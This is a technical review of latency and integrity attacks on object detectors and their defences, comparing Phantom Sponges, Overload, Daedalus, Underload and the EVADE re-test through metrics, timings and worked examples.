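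The two surveys define the false positive rate, which measures phantom boxes, differently. Winter and colleagues define it as the share of reported boxes that are false, which is 1 minus precision. Nguyen and colleagues divide the number of false boxes by the number of false boxes plus true negatives. This second formula works for classifiers but not for detectors, because there is no natural way to count the places where a detector correctly drew no box.

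### Measures of late output

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes entering NMS | how much work NMS has to do | how fast the computer does it |
| Boxes leaving NMS | how many detections the tracker receives | how much work NMS did |
| NMS time | the delay in this step | the rest of the system |
| End-to-end time | the delay of the complete answer | which step caused it |
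| Frames per second | the average rate | single frames that arrive very late |
| Missed deadlines | the share of frames that are too late | how late they are |

Some of the terms in the Overload results can mislead. Chen and colleagues call the candidates that enter NMS "objects" and the detections that leave it "boxes". Their "time" includes the network and NMS but not a tracker.

Counts are easier to reproduce than times because they don't depend on the processor. The EVADE re-test used counts for this reason, according to the latency survey by Gu and colleagues, but it counted the boxes leaving NMS. NMS returns at most 300 boxes by default, so that count is 300 whether 300 or 20,000 boxes survive.

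Researchers often summarise a slowdown as an amplification factor. Gu and colleagues define it as

AF = M(attacked image) / median of M over matched clean images

where M can be a time, a number of boxes or the energy used. If the attacker started from a particular clean image, the value for that image replaces the median. The choice of M matters a great deal. For the strongest version of Groundswell on the small YOLOv5, the factor is 188 for boxes entering NMS but only 2.7 for total time.

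The slowdown factor also depends on how long clean images take. Overload made a Jetson NX about 13 times slower in one test and 10 times slower in another, mainly because clean images took 16 milliseconds (ms) in the first test and 23 ms in the second. A factor is much easier to interpret if the paper also gives the clean and attacked times.

### Ten cars under three attacks

Suppose a picture contains ten cars. On the clean image, the detector finds all ten, with scores between 0.6 and 0.9, and takes 16 ms.

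A hiding attack removes every box from eight of ten cars and leaves the other two detected, without changing the processing time. Recall is 2/10 and precision is 2/2. Under COCO's rules, precision is 1 at the 21 recall levels from 0 to 0.20 and 0 at the other 80, so average precision (AP) is 21/101, or about 0.21.

A flooding attack instead adds 1,000 phantom boxes, all with lower scores than the boxes around the cars. In this example, 22,000 candidates have to enter NMS to produce them, and the frame takes 200 ms, as it might on a Jetson NX. The detector still finds every car, so recall is 10/10, but precision is only 10/1,010, about 1 percent. AP is still 1.00 because the evaluator adds boxes in order from highest score to lowest. The first ten are all correct, so recall reaches its maximum while precision is still 1, and the 1,000 false boxes that follow don't lower AP.

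*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes the same effect for a single false box, and *Beyond mAP* (2022) treats it as a basic shortcoming of AP.

If the phantom boxes have higher confidence scores than the boxes on the cars, the evaluator counts 1,000 false boxes before it reaches the first car. Precision after k cars is k/(1,000 + k), which peaks at 10/1,010 on the tenth and last car. COCO's rules apply this peak value to every recall level, so AP falls to about 0.01.

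| | Clean | Hiding | Flood, phantoms score lower | Flood, phantoms score higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars detected | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Recall | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| AP | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Time (ms) | 16 | 16 | 200 | 200 |

The two floods contain the same number of boxes and take the same time, but their AP scores are at opposite ends of the scale. If m phantoms outscore all ten cars, AP is 10/(10 + m). One such phantom lowers it to 0.91, ten to 0.50 and a hundred to 0.09. With 38, the detector still finds every car, but AP is 0.21, the same as under the hiding attack. AP therefore depends mostly on the first few high-scoring phantoms, while NMS time depends on the total number of candidates, which is in the thousands.

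The limit on reported boxes and the confidence threshold can both change these results. If the detector reports at most 300 boxes, the flood of high-scoring false boxes fills all 300 places, so no cars are reported and recall drops to zero. A hiding attack that lowers eight cars' scores from 0.8 to 0.2 removes them from the output in normal use, where the threshold is 0.25. But AP is measured with a threshold near zero, so it stays at 1.00 as long as no false box outscores the cars.

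Attacks that flood a detector with extra boxes seem to differ in how much they reduce its accuracy. In tests by Winter and colleagues, Phantom Sponges reduced YOLOv3's mAP by only 16 percent. Its loss stops raising a box's score once the score reaches the confidence threshold. Overload's loss has no such limit, and the attack reduced mAP to almost zero. The comparison is loose because Overload also computes a new perturbation for every image.

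### Scoring late boxes against the current scene

AP does not measure delay, because it compares each box with the frame it came from. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) proposes "streaming accuracy", which compares the latest available output with what is in front of the camera at that moment. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) uses the AP version, called sAP. Slow detectors score badly on sAP because they skip frames and their boxes lag behind moving objects.

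In the low-scoring flood, sAP would fall if the cars were moving but not if they were parked, so in moving traffic it would reveal a delay that AP doesn't. But because sAP combines both kinds of harm in one number, a low sAP doesn't show whether the boxes were late or wrong from the start.

Hiding an object can also delay its detection in a way that barely affects mAP. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) tested the effect of missing each object in its first five frames, or 167 ms at 30 frames per second. mAP hardly changed, because five frames are a small part of a video, but all three measures of detection delay got worse.

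### A common benchmark for digital attacks

Winter and colleagues published their benchmark in February 2026 because they considered attacks almost impossible to compare from the original papers. Researchers had used different datasets, or different parts of the same one, and different detectors, success rates and definitions of ε. Results can also differ greatly between two versions of the same detector. The untargeted TOG attack lowered mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 percent on its authors' own YOLOv3, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 percent on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used software library.

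The benchmark tests four attacks: two that cause mislabelling (CAA and EBAD), one that distorts features (OSFD), and Phantom Sponges. It runs them on seven detectors trained on COCO and tested on PASCAL VOC 2007 with an IoU threshold of 0.5. It includes no hiding attack because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with public code.

Besides mAP, they use two measures to separate location errors from class errors. APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a car labelled "bus" still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is

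CSR = correctly located and labelled objects / all real objects

For each real object, the evaluator takes the highest-scoring box that overlaps it enough and checks the label. Applied to the ten cars, the two measures give:

| What the attack does | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| hides eight cars | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| moves eight boxes too far from their cars | 0.21 or less | 0.20 |
| labels eight cars "bus" | 1.00 | 0.20 |
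| adds 1,000 phantoms that score lower | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| adds 1,000 phantoms that score higher | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Together, the two measures reveal mislabelling and high-scoring phantom boxes, but they don't distinguish hidden cars from misplaced boxes. Under Winter and colleagues' formula, a hidden object lowers CSR as much as a mislabelled one does, although they describe CSR as independent of localisation failures. Adding many low-scoring boxes affects neither measure.

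The benchmark results fit these patterns. Without an attack, YOLOv3 scored 79.6 for APloc and 85.8 for CSR. EBAD at ε = 30 lowered these scores to 64.1 and 42.0, as expected from an attack on labels. OSFD lowered them to 5.2 and 25.6. The detector still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects under OSFD, so confident false boxes probably account for much of the drop in APloc.

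Phantom Sponges is meant to delay the detector, but Winter and colleagues did not measure detection time. The benchmark therefore can't show how well the attack works, although its results of 71.6 and 76.0 make it look like the weakest.

### Transfer to transformer detectors

The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. Winter and colleagues computed each attack on the model shown in brackets. CAA used both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

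| Detector | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | Phantom Sponges (YOLOv3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin backbone | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
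| DINO, Swin backbone | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD does the most damage overall. It is also less visible than CAA and EBAD at these settings, as measured by LPIPS. It took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer detectors. The results for DINO support this, but DETR, also a transformer, lost about 90 percent of its mAP to OSFD. It also lost far more to CAA and EBAD than the convolutional detector YOLOX did. A detector's age and accuracy may therefore matter as much as whether it is a transformer.

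The backbone, the part of a detector that extracts image features, seems to matter as well. OSFD hurt DINO most when Winter and colleagues computed the attack on Mask R-CNN, which, like DINO, had a Swin transformer as its backbone. Attacks designed with access to DINO can also harm it, as Yahn and colleagues showed with AFOG.

### Training on attacked images

Winter and colleagues also trained YOLOv3 further on attacked images and tested it against all four attacks. The table shows mAP in percent, with OSFD computed on YOLOv3.

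| Further training on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

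The mixture works best because training on OSFD protects broadly and training on EBAD protects against strong mislabelling attacks. Adding clean images to the training set helped little. When a quarter of the training images were attacked, a detector trained on CAA gained only about two points on clean images, and its score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

These figures probably overstate the protection. The detector trained on EBAD scored 70.0 under a weaker version of EBAD, more than its 68.7 on clean images. Winter and colleagues probably reused the old attacked images, since an attack recomputed for the newly trained weights would be unlikely to raise the score. An attacker with access to those weights would likely do more damage.

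Training on Phantom Sponges restored most of the lost accuracy, but the benchmark doesn't show whether it also restored speed. Gu and colleagues report that the defence in *Can't Slow me Down* raised speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX.

### Rules for reporting time

In their survey, Gu and colleagues give three rules for calculating an amplification factor:

1. Choose the clean images without using the attacked quantity. If researchers select the baseline by attacked latency, the attack influences the value it is compared with.
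2. Don't count repeated timings of one image as separate samples. They show how noisy the clock is, not how much the effect varies between images.
3. Don't present ratios to a single clean median as if each attacked image had its own clean partner.

Pairing each attacked frame with its clean version can give a different slowdown than comparing the two medians. Suppose three clean frames take 10, 20 and 30 ms, and the same frames take 30, 20 and 40 ms under attack. The median time rises from 20 to 30 ms, a factor of 1.5, but the factors for the individual frames are 3, 1 and 1.33, with a median of 1.33.

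Ratios are also undefined when the clean value is zero, as it often is for missed deadlines. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the increase in percentage points, so if an attack raises the share of missed deadlines from 0 to 62 percent, the reported increase is 62 points. They also recommend reporting how late the late frames were and how many came in a row. At 30 frames per second, missing 10 percent of deadlines in a minute could mean one late frame every third of a second, or six seconds with every frame late.

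The tests of TrackFlood follow much of this advice. Gu and colleagues fixed the processor's clock speed, discarded 20 warm-up runs, timed the detector and tracker separately, and compared medians on identical frames. They also reported that with YOLOv10 and the tracker BOT-SORT, at a budget of 8/255, the slowest 1 percent of frames took about 43 ms or longer. Their "end-to-end" time leaves out preparing the image and decoding the detector's output. If those steps take a fixed time, including them would make the slowdown factors smaller.

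### When one slow step barely slows the system

Suppose a step normally takes up a share f of the total time, and an attack makes it A times slower. If the steps run one after another and nothing else changes, Gu and colleagues' survey gives the slowdown of the whole system as

A_total = 1 + f · (A − 1)

Phantom Sponges reports timings that can be used to test this formula. In its driving clips, NMS took 3 of the 24.7 ms per frame, so f is 0.12. The attack raised NMS time to 40.5 ms, so A is 13.5. The formula gives a total slowdown of 2.5, which matches the measured rise from 24.7 to 62.2 ms.

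Attacks on trackers also slow the whole pipeline less than the part they target. SlowTrack made tracking 454 times slower on average, but the whole pipeline only 28 times slower. By the formula, tracking would normally take about 6 percent of the total time, but this estimate is rough because both figures are averages over several tests.

An attack can greatly increase a step's share of the total processing time. Based on SlowTrack's averages, tracking's share would grow from 6 to about 97 percent. The tracker's share of about 99 percent in *SlowPerception* is also its share under attack.

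Whether the system misses a deadline D also depends on its normal total time T. It does so only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

On the driving clips, NMS must become more than 3.8 times slower for the average frame to miss a 33 ms deadline, and more than 26 times slower for it to miss a 100 ms deadline. The 13.5-fold slowdown from Phantom Sponges would make the average frame miss the 33 ms deadline but not the 100 ms one.

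## What the published comparisons show

Nearly every paper on latency attacks mentions integrity attacks, but few compare the two experimentally. Most mention them only in the introduction, to show what is new about their own attack. A few include an integrity attack in a table of results. The most informative comparisons come from research on defences, which tests whether a detector trained to resist integrity attacks also withstands latency attacks that flood it with phantom boxes.

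### Integrity attacks as a contrast

Shapira and colleagues introduce Phantom Sponges by listing earlier attacks that used stickers, a cardboard plate, T-shirts and a patch on the camera lens, and note that all of them targeted integrity. Chen and colleagues name four goals of earlier attacks (creating, hiding, mislabelling and misplacing objects) before presenting Overload. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *CP-FREEZER* for cooperative perception, in which connected cars share and combine sensor data.

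The contrast fairly describes the attacks' goals, but it doesn't show which kind does more harm or is easier to carry out, because the experiments don't include the listed attacks. Shapira and colleagues, for example, use random noise as their baseline rather than a hiding or mislabelling attack.

### Nobody seems to have timed a hiding attack

The tests of Phantom Sponges and Overload, the EVADE re-test and the defence study *Can't Slow me Down* give no running time for a detector under a hiding or mislabelling attack. No such measurement seems to exist. Papers on integrity attacks report seconds per image, but nearly all of that time is spent computing the attack.

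The survey by Gu and colleagues describes one line of research in which attackers time a detector while trying to fool it. An attacker who sees only the final output can use the running time of non-maximum suppression (NMS) to learn something about the hidden candidate boxes. These attackers don't try to increase the running time.

The missing result for hiding attacks, their effect on processing time, is fairly predictable. Hiding an object reduces the number of boxes that reach non-maximum suppression (NMS), and in the Phantom Sponges driving clips NMS normally took 3 of the 24.7 milliseconds (ms) per frame. Even removing every box could therefore save at most 3 ms. A mislabelling attack leaves the number of boxes almost unchanged, so it should have even less effect.

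But such predictions can be wrong. Gu and colleagues cite a study of a language model that stops computing early once it is confident of its answer. Ordinary attacks meant to make the model misclassify text also slowed it down, because they made its confidence fluctuate. Among attacks on detectors, those that create objects are the most likely to cause an accidental delay, so timing one of them would be more informative than timing an attack that hides objects.

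### Overload's comparison table, row by row

The best-known table that lists an integrity attack alongside latency attacks comes from Chen and colleagues. It includes Daedalus, an attack designed to produce false detections, which shrinks boxes so that they survive NMS.

| Attack | L2 budget | Candidates | Recall against the clean image | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | 70 | 19,000 | 18% | not given |
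| Phantom Sponges | 30 | 9,000 | 77% | not given |
| Overload | 15 | 20,000 | 44% | below 0.001 |
| Daedalus | not given | 1,500 | not given | below 0.001 |

The figures for Phantom Sponges match those that Shapira and colleagues published for driving images. These results are for a universal perturbation, which has to work on every frame. The attack gave weight to preserving detections of the real objects in the row with a budget of 30 but not in the row with a budget of 70, which explains much of the difference in recall.

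Overload reaches 20,000 candidates with less than a quarter of the larger budget, but it computes a new perturbation for each image, and Chen and colleagues ran it on COCO images. A perturbation made for one image can usually achieve more with a smaller change than one that must work on all images. The table therefore can't show how much of Overload's advantage comes from its loss function.

Under Overload, recall can be 44 percent while mAP is almost zero because only mAP counts false boxes. The detector reported 2,250 boxes on the median image in Overload's main test. If an image with that many boxes contains ten objects, the detector finds four of them, and every false box has a higher confidence score than the four correct ones, average precision is about 0.0007.

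Chen and colleagues' figure of 1,500 for Daedalus is hard to interpret. The Daedalus paper reported about 2,900 boxes per image on YOLOv3 after NMS, so at least that many must have entered NMS. Chen and colleagues seem to have run the attack themselves, since they report how much computation it took, but they don't state its perturbation budget. Their lower count may come from a different detector or different settings.

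The table contains no times, although two of the three attacks are meant to cause delay. In Chen and colleagues' model, NMS time grows with the square of the number of candidates, so an image with 20,000 candidates should take only about 11 percent more NMS time than one with 19,000. The 1,500 candidates that Daedalus produces probably cause no noticeable delay on a Jetson NX, where 4,098 candidates added only about 2 ms.

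Chen and colleagues warn that these results "should not be over-interpreted", because the other two attacks have different goals and perturbation limits. But they also describe Overload as more effective than existing methods. The table supports that claim only if effectiveness is measured by the number of candidates per unit of budget, and only if we ignore the differences in images and type of perturbation.

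Two other conclusions are better supported. Daedalus and Overload both reduce mAP to practically zero, although one sends 13 times as many candidates to NMS as the other. A detector's accuracy under attack is therefore a poor guide to its delay. Overload is also much faster to compute than Daedalus. On the same type of GPU, generating ten Daedalus images one after another took about 145 minutes, while generating a batch of 16 Overload images took about 3 minutes. Daedalus also needed slightly more memory, even though it tracked only some of the boxes.

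### The same attacks at equal budgets

*Can't Slow me Down* compares the three attacks more fairly, testing them all on the small YOLOv5 model (YOLOv5s) with the same L2 budgets and the same PASCAL VOC images. Without an attack, the detector scored 73.3 percent mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| L2 budget | Daedalus | Phantom Sponges | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| 20 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 66.1 |
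| 30 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 51.2 |
| 50 | 41.1 | 32.9 | 17.1 |
| 70 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

At every budget, Daedalus reduces accuracy the least of the three attacks and Overload reduces it the most, even though Daedalus is the one designed to produce wrong outputs and accuracy is the usual measure of them. The comparison may put Daedalus at a disadvantage, because its optimisation is slow and might not finish in a limited number of steps.

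These results also conflict with Overload's own table, which lists an mAP below 0.001 at a budget of 15. In the later test, the detector still scored 66.1 percent at a budget of 20. On COCO, YOLOv5s still scored 7.9 percent in that test even at a budget of 70, so the dataset doesn't explain the gap. The later test used attack settings from Phantom Sponges, which may suit Overload badly. A budget of 15 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the budget Overload needs to flood a detector.

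*Can't Slow me Down* also times Daedalus, which makes Daedalus the closest thing to a timed integrity attack. Only Phantom Sponges and Overload pushed the total time past the limit for 30 frames per second, and they did so even on an A100 data-centre GPU. At the same budget, Daedalus lowered accuracy to 12.8 percent, not far from the results for the other two.

### Two versions of Phantom Sponges

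The enhanced version of Phantom Sponges, which penalises overlap directly, increased NMS time by up to 550 percent on YOLOv5s, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues. If the baseline is the clean image, NMS took up to 6.5 times as long.

In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the original version raised NMS time from 2.2 to 37.1 ms, an increase of almost 1,600 percent, when it made no attempt to keep the real objects. The two papers used different computers and weighted the loss differently, so comparing their percentages doesn't show whether the new version is stronger.

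A better overlap term also has a limited effect, because boxes that survive NMS can at most double its running time. Any larger increase has to come from additional candidates.

### Defences designed for wrong outputs

Researchers had trained detectors to resist integrity attacks for several years before anyone proposed a defence against latency attacks. *Can't Slow me Down* compares two of the older training methods with a new one, Underload. All three are forms of adversarial training.

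The older methods differ in the errors they provoke. MTD, from 2019, uses the detector's separate losses for class and position. OOD, from 2022, attacks the objectness loss. Underload also attacks the objectness loss, but concentrates on the background, and works as follows:

1. It computes a perturbation that raises the objectness loss, using four steps and a budget of 1/255.
2. It removes the perturbation from masked areas over the real objects.
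3. It updates the weights to reduce the detector's whole loss on the altered image.
4. It enlarges the mask and repeats the training until the number of candidates under attack reaches the most that the computer can process in time.

The study concentrates on the background because phantoms appear there first. In its tests, an attacker needed to change fewer pixels per phantom on the background than on a real object. The background's content also affected which phantoms were easier to create. Cars were easier than boats on a racing track, boats were easier on a beach, and there was no difference on a plain black image.

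A larger mask raises accuracy on clean images, since the training then disturbs less of each picture, but it also lets an attacker create more phantoms. On VOC, accuracy under attack was highest when the mask covered about 90 percent of the size of each object. (The paper's text describes the mask as shrinking during training, but its pseudocode enlarges it, which fits the purpose better.)

The limit in the last step comes from a simple model of NMS time. If n candidates enter NMS, the detector meets its deadline T when

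a·n² + b·n < T − T_network

Here a depends on how fast the GPU calculates overlaps, b on how fast data moves between the GPU and the main processor, and T_network is the network's own running time. The squared term dominates on small devices such as the Jetson. On desktop GPUs, data transfer takes up most of the time. The largest permitted number of candidates is

n = [ −b + √( b² + 4a·(T − T_network) ) ] / (2a)

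The paper's printed formula has a minus sign under the square root and omits the −b, so it would give no real solution for long deadlines.

Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that this limit is roughly 13,000 candidates for a Jetson NX at 30 frames per second, which allows 33 ms per frame. One image with 13,104 candidates took 30.2 ms, and another with 12,632 took 39.7 ms. YOLOv5 can produce about twice that many candidates.

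### How much accuracy the older methods restore

The table shows the mAP of YOLOv5s on VOC, in percent, with an L2 budget of 70 for every attack.

| Attack | Ordinary training | MTD | OOD | Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 68.9 |
| Daedalus | 12.8 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| Phantom Sponges | 7.5 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| Overload | 4.5 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 53.3 |

Training against integrity attacks, as MTD does, restores most of the accuracy lost to latency attacks. Under Overload, MTD recovers 44.9 points and Underload recovers 48.8. Under Daedalus, the two are practically equal, and MTD does slightly better (50.9 percent compared with 50.5) when the NMS overlap limit is at YOLOv5's default of 0.45.

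Underload's clearest advantage over MTD is its accuracy on clean images, where it loses 4.4 points compared with MTD's 15.6. The Overload attack then lowers Underload's score by 15.6 points and MTD's by 8.3, but Underload still scores higher under attack because it starts from a higher score.

Underload's advantage over the older methods mostly disappears on other datasets. With YOLOv5s, it beats the better of MTD and OOD by at most 0.7 points under attack on COCO and on BDD, a dataset of driving images. All three methods also considerably reduce accuracy on clean BDD images, which matters because a car may never encounter an attack. Underload reduces it from 50.7 to 34.6 percent.

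The protection extends to perturbations far larger than those used in training. At 640 by 640 pixels, changing every value by 1/255 gives an L2 size of about 4.3, one sixteenth of the test budget.

### Why the protection carries over

According to *Can't Slow me Down*, this happens because a latency attack and an attack on objectness push the detector in nearly the same direction. Raising the objectness loss of a candidate on empty road raises its objectness score, and the latency attack Overload raises the same kind of score to get more candidates into NMS.

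To test this, the researchers altered each image once with Overload's loss and once with the objectness loss, and compared the detector's two outputs by cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two outputs written as lists of numbers. A value of 1 means the lists are proportional to each other, and 0 means they have nothing in common by this measure. For most images the similarity was between 0.875 and 0.95. When the researchers replaced the objectness loss with the class loss, the similarity was between 0 and 0.2.

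The match helps to explain why OOD works, but not why MTD works equally well. Across three detectors, three datasets and three attacks, MTD gives higher accuracy than OOD in 18 of the 27 combinations, even though OOD attacks objectness directly and so should protect better. The researchers suggest that a detector's losses are intertwined, so training against one also affects the others. If so, the similarity between the two attacks is only part of the reason, and general robustness to small changes in the image may contribute as much.

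Similar outputs can also cause different delays. When Chen and colleagues ran Overload with −log(1 − c), which resembles the objectness loss for background, the detector processed the attacked images in less than a sixth of the time it took with a logarithmic loss. This difference matters greatly to an attacker but may matter less for training, because both losses expose the detector to the same kind of phantom.

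### Restored accuracy and restored speed

*Can't Slow me Down* includes timings for detectors with ordinary training and with Underload. The table gives total times in milliseconds for versions converted with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for faster inference.

| Detector | GPU | Clean | Overload, ordinary training | Overload, Underload training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 31.0 |
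| YOLOv5s | Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 19.9 |
| YOLOv5s | GTX 1650 Ti (laptop) | 14.1 | 64.9 | 14.0 |
| YOLOv5s | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 | 28.6 | 6.3 |
| YOLOv8s | Jetson Xavier NX | 42.2 | 45.7 | 40.3 |
| YOLOv8s | Jetson Orin NX | 18.2 | 21.7 | 18.1 |

Underload returns every detector to about its normal speed. The tables give no times for the older methods, MTD and OOD, so it is unclear whether they restore speed as well as accuracy. They may well do so, since a detector with thousands of confident phantoms could hardly reach 49 percent mAP. But phantoms that score lower than the real objects barely reduce mAP, and Phantom Sponges stops raising a box's score once it passes the confidence threshold. A detector could therefore regain much of its accuracy and still send thousands of low-scoring candidates to NMS.

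TrackShield, a defence for trackers, shows the opposite pattern. It limits how many tracks and detections the tracker may compare in each frame, and removes tracks that look like phantoms. Gu and colleagues report that, on a Jetson AGX Orin, it reduced the tracking time under SlowTrack from 139.9 to 6.3 ms and the share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline from 100 to 0.7 percent. It did not restore the tracker's accuracy.

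TrackShield also controls only the step it guards. In a test with a tracker that compares the appearance of objects, the comparison ran before TrackShield acted and still took about 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. Even without an attack, the tracker's accuracy, measured by MOTA, fell from 57.19 to 14.70 at TrackShield's most aggressive setting and by less than one point at a cautious one.

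### The EVADE re-test

*Latency NMS Attacks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, introduces a test framework called EVADE and uses it to check how well four published attacks work in realistic deployments. Each attack's designers had measured it under conditions they chose themselves. The abstract concludes that NMS latency attacks in their current form are "just fantasy". The attacks did not produce the delays their designers had claimed, did not transfer to other models, and did not slow the detector beyond the time limits of the tasks that depend on it.

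According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the four attacks were Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, an enhanced version of Phantom Sponges, and Overload. These were the only NMS latency attacks with public code. The researchers generated 114 sets of attacked images and ran tests across 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three file formats and three datasets. They also tested models whose numbers had been rounded to 8 bits, a common way to save memory and time.

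The study's strongest results are on transfer. No attack worked on another YOLO version, or even on another size of the same version. The universal perturbations from the two Phantom Sponges versions also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets contained driving images. All four attacks still worked after conversion to a different file format, and Overload also worked after rounding to 8 bits.

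Phantom Sponges and Overload had also reported that their attacks transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way these networks mix features from several resolutions. Both attacks can affect several models at once if the attacker trains on all of them, so an attacker can cover a list of likely targets but not an unknown model.

The EVADE paper also tested defences, including PDM-Pure, which uses an image-generating model to remove adversarial changes from pictures. Although PDM-Pure was not designed to counter delays, it cut the number of boxes reported by the smallest YOLOv8 model under attack from 152–300 to 5, the same as for clean images. JPEG compression did almost as well on that model and left many phantoms only under Overload, where 55 boxes remained. It was less reliable on a YOLOv12 model, where 64 boxes remained under Daedalus.

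A weakness of these tests is that the attacker didn't know about the cleaning step. Gu and colleagues describe a different latency attack, on a camera that sends difficult images to a cloud server. There, the attackers adapted to the defenses and defeated all twelve simple image treatments the researchers tried, including JPEG compression.

### The reply to EVADE

Gu and colleagues accept that the re-test is strong evidence against the practical value of these attacks, but they raise two objections to how widely its results apply.

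EVADE timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes instead of timing every attack on all seven hardware platforms. It then calculated how many candidates an attack would need to exceed an application's time limit of 100 to 500 ms, and concluded that no attack could produce enough when NMS runs on a GPU. The method is reasonable, but the conclusion rests partly on a calculation and depends on the chosen limits.

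The other objection is that EVADE mainly measures how many boxes leave NMS. The lower counts with a cap of 10 boxes therefore show that the tracker receives fewer boxes, but not how long NMS took. That cap matches the number of objects in individual COCO photos, but in heavy traffic it would discard real cars and pedestrians.

Direct measurements from other studies only partly agree with EVADE's conclusion. Under Overload, the Jetson NX averaged 230 ms per image in Chen and colleagues' pipeline, and the Jetson Xavier NX took 418.5 ms in the Underload tests. Both times exceed a 100 ms limit but meet a 500 ms limit. The Jetson Orin NX took 87.7 or 100.8 ms, depending on the file format. In both papers' tables, the laptop, desktop and data-centre GPUs took less than 70 ms, but all except one took more than 33 ms. The studies may also differ in how they divided NMS between the GPU and the main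 processor.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the deadline. Papers on latency attacks often use 33 ms, and by that standard many of the attacks succeed. EVADE counts an attack as successful only if the delay would disturb the task that uses the detections, and by that standard few succeed. The second standard is closer to what matters for safety, but 500 ms is a generous allowance for a car. In driving simulations of DetStorm, a projector attack, a delay of 270 ms was enough to cause dangerous braking.

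The re-test left out DetStorm because its code is not public. EVADE argues that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, which Gu and colleagues call an inference rather than a measurement. The re-test covered only detectors, but the tracker accounted for a large share of the delay in DetStorm's tests and most of it in SlowTrack's, so EVADE's results can't establish how serious those attacks are.

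### Newer detectors leave less room for delay

The number of candidates a network can produce limits any attack on NMS, and YOLOv8 can produce only a third as many as YOLOv5. Gu and colleagues report that in the re-test, with NMS on the main processor instead of a GPU, attacks on YOLOv5 could exceed even a 2-second limit, while attacks on YOLOv8 stayed below half a second.

In Chen and colleagues' tests on the small YOLOv8 model, Overload produced 8,313 of the 8,400 possible candidates on the median image, so a stronger attack could add almost none. Even the full 8,400 is well below the roughly 13,000 candidates that their Jetson could process in 33 ms.

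The timings in *Can't Slow me Down* are consistent with this. Overload added 388 and 69 ms to YOLOv5s on the two Jetson computers, but only 3.5 ms to YOLOv8s on each. It still cut the mAP of YOLOv8s on VOC from 82.5 to 7.7 percent, so an attack designed to cause delay mainly causes wrong detections against this newer detector.
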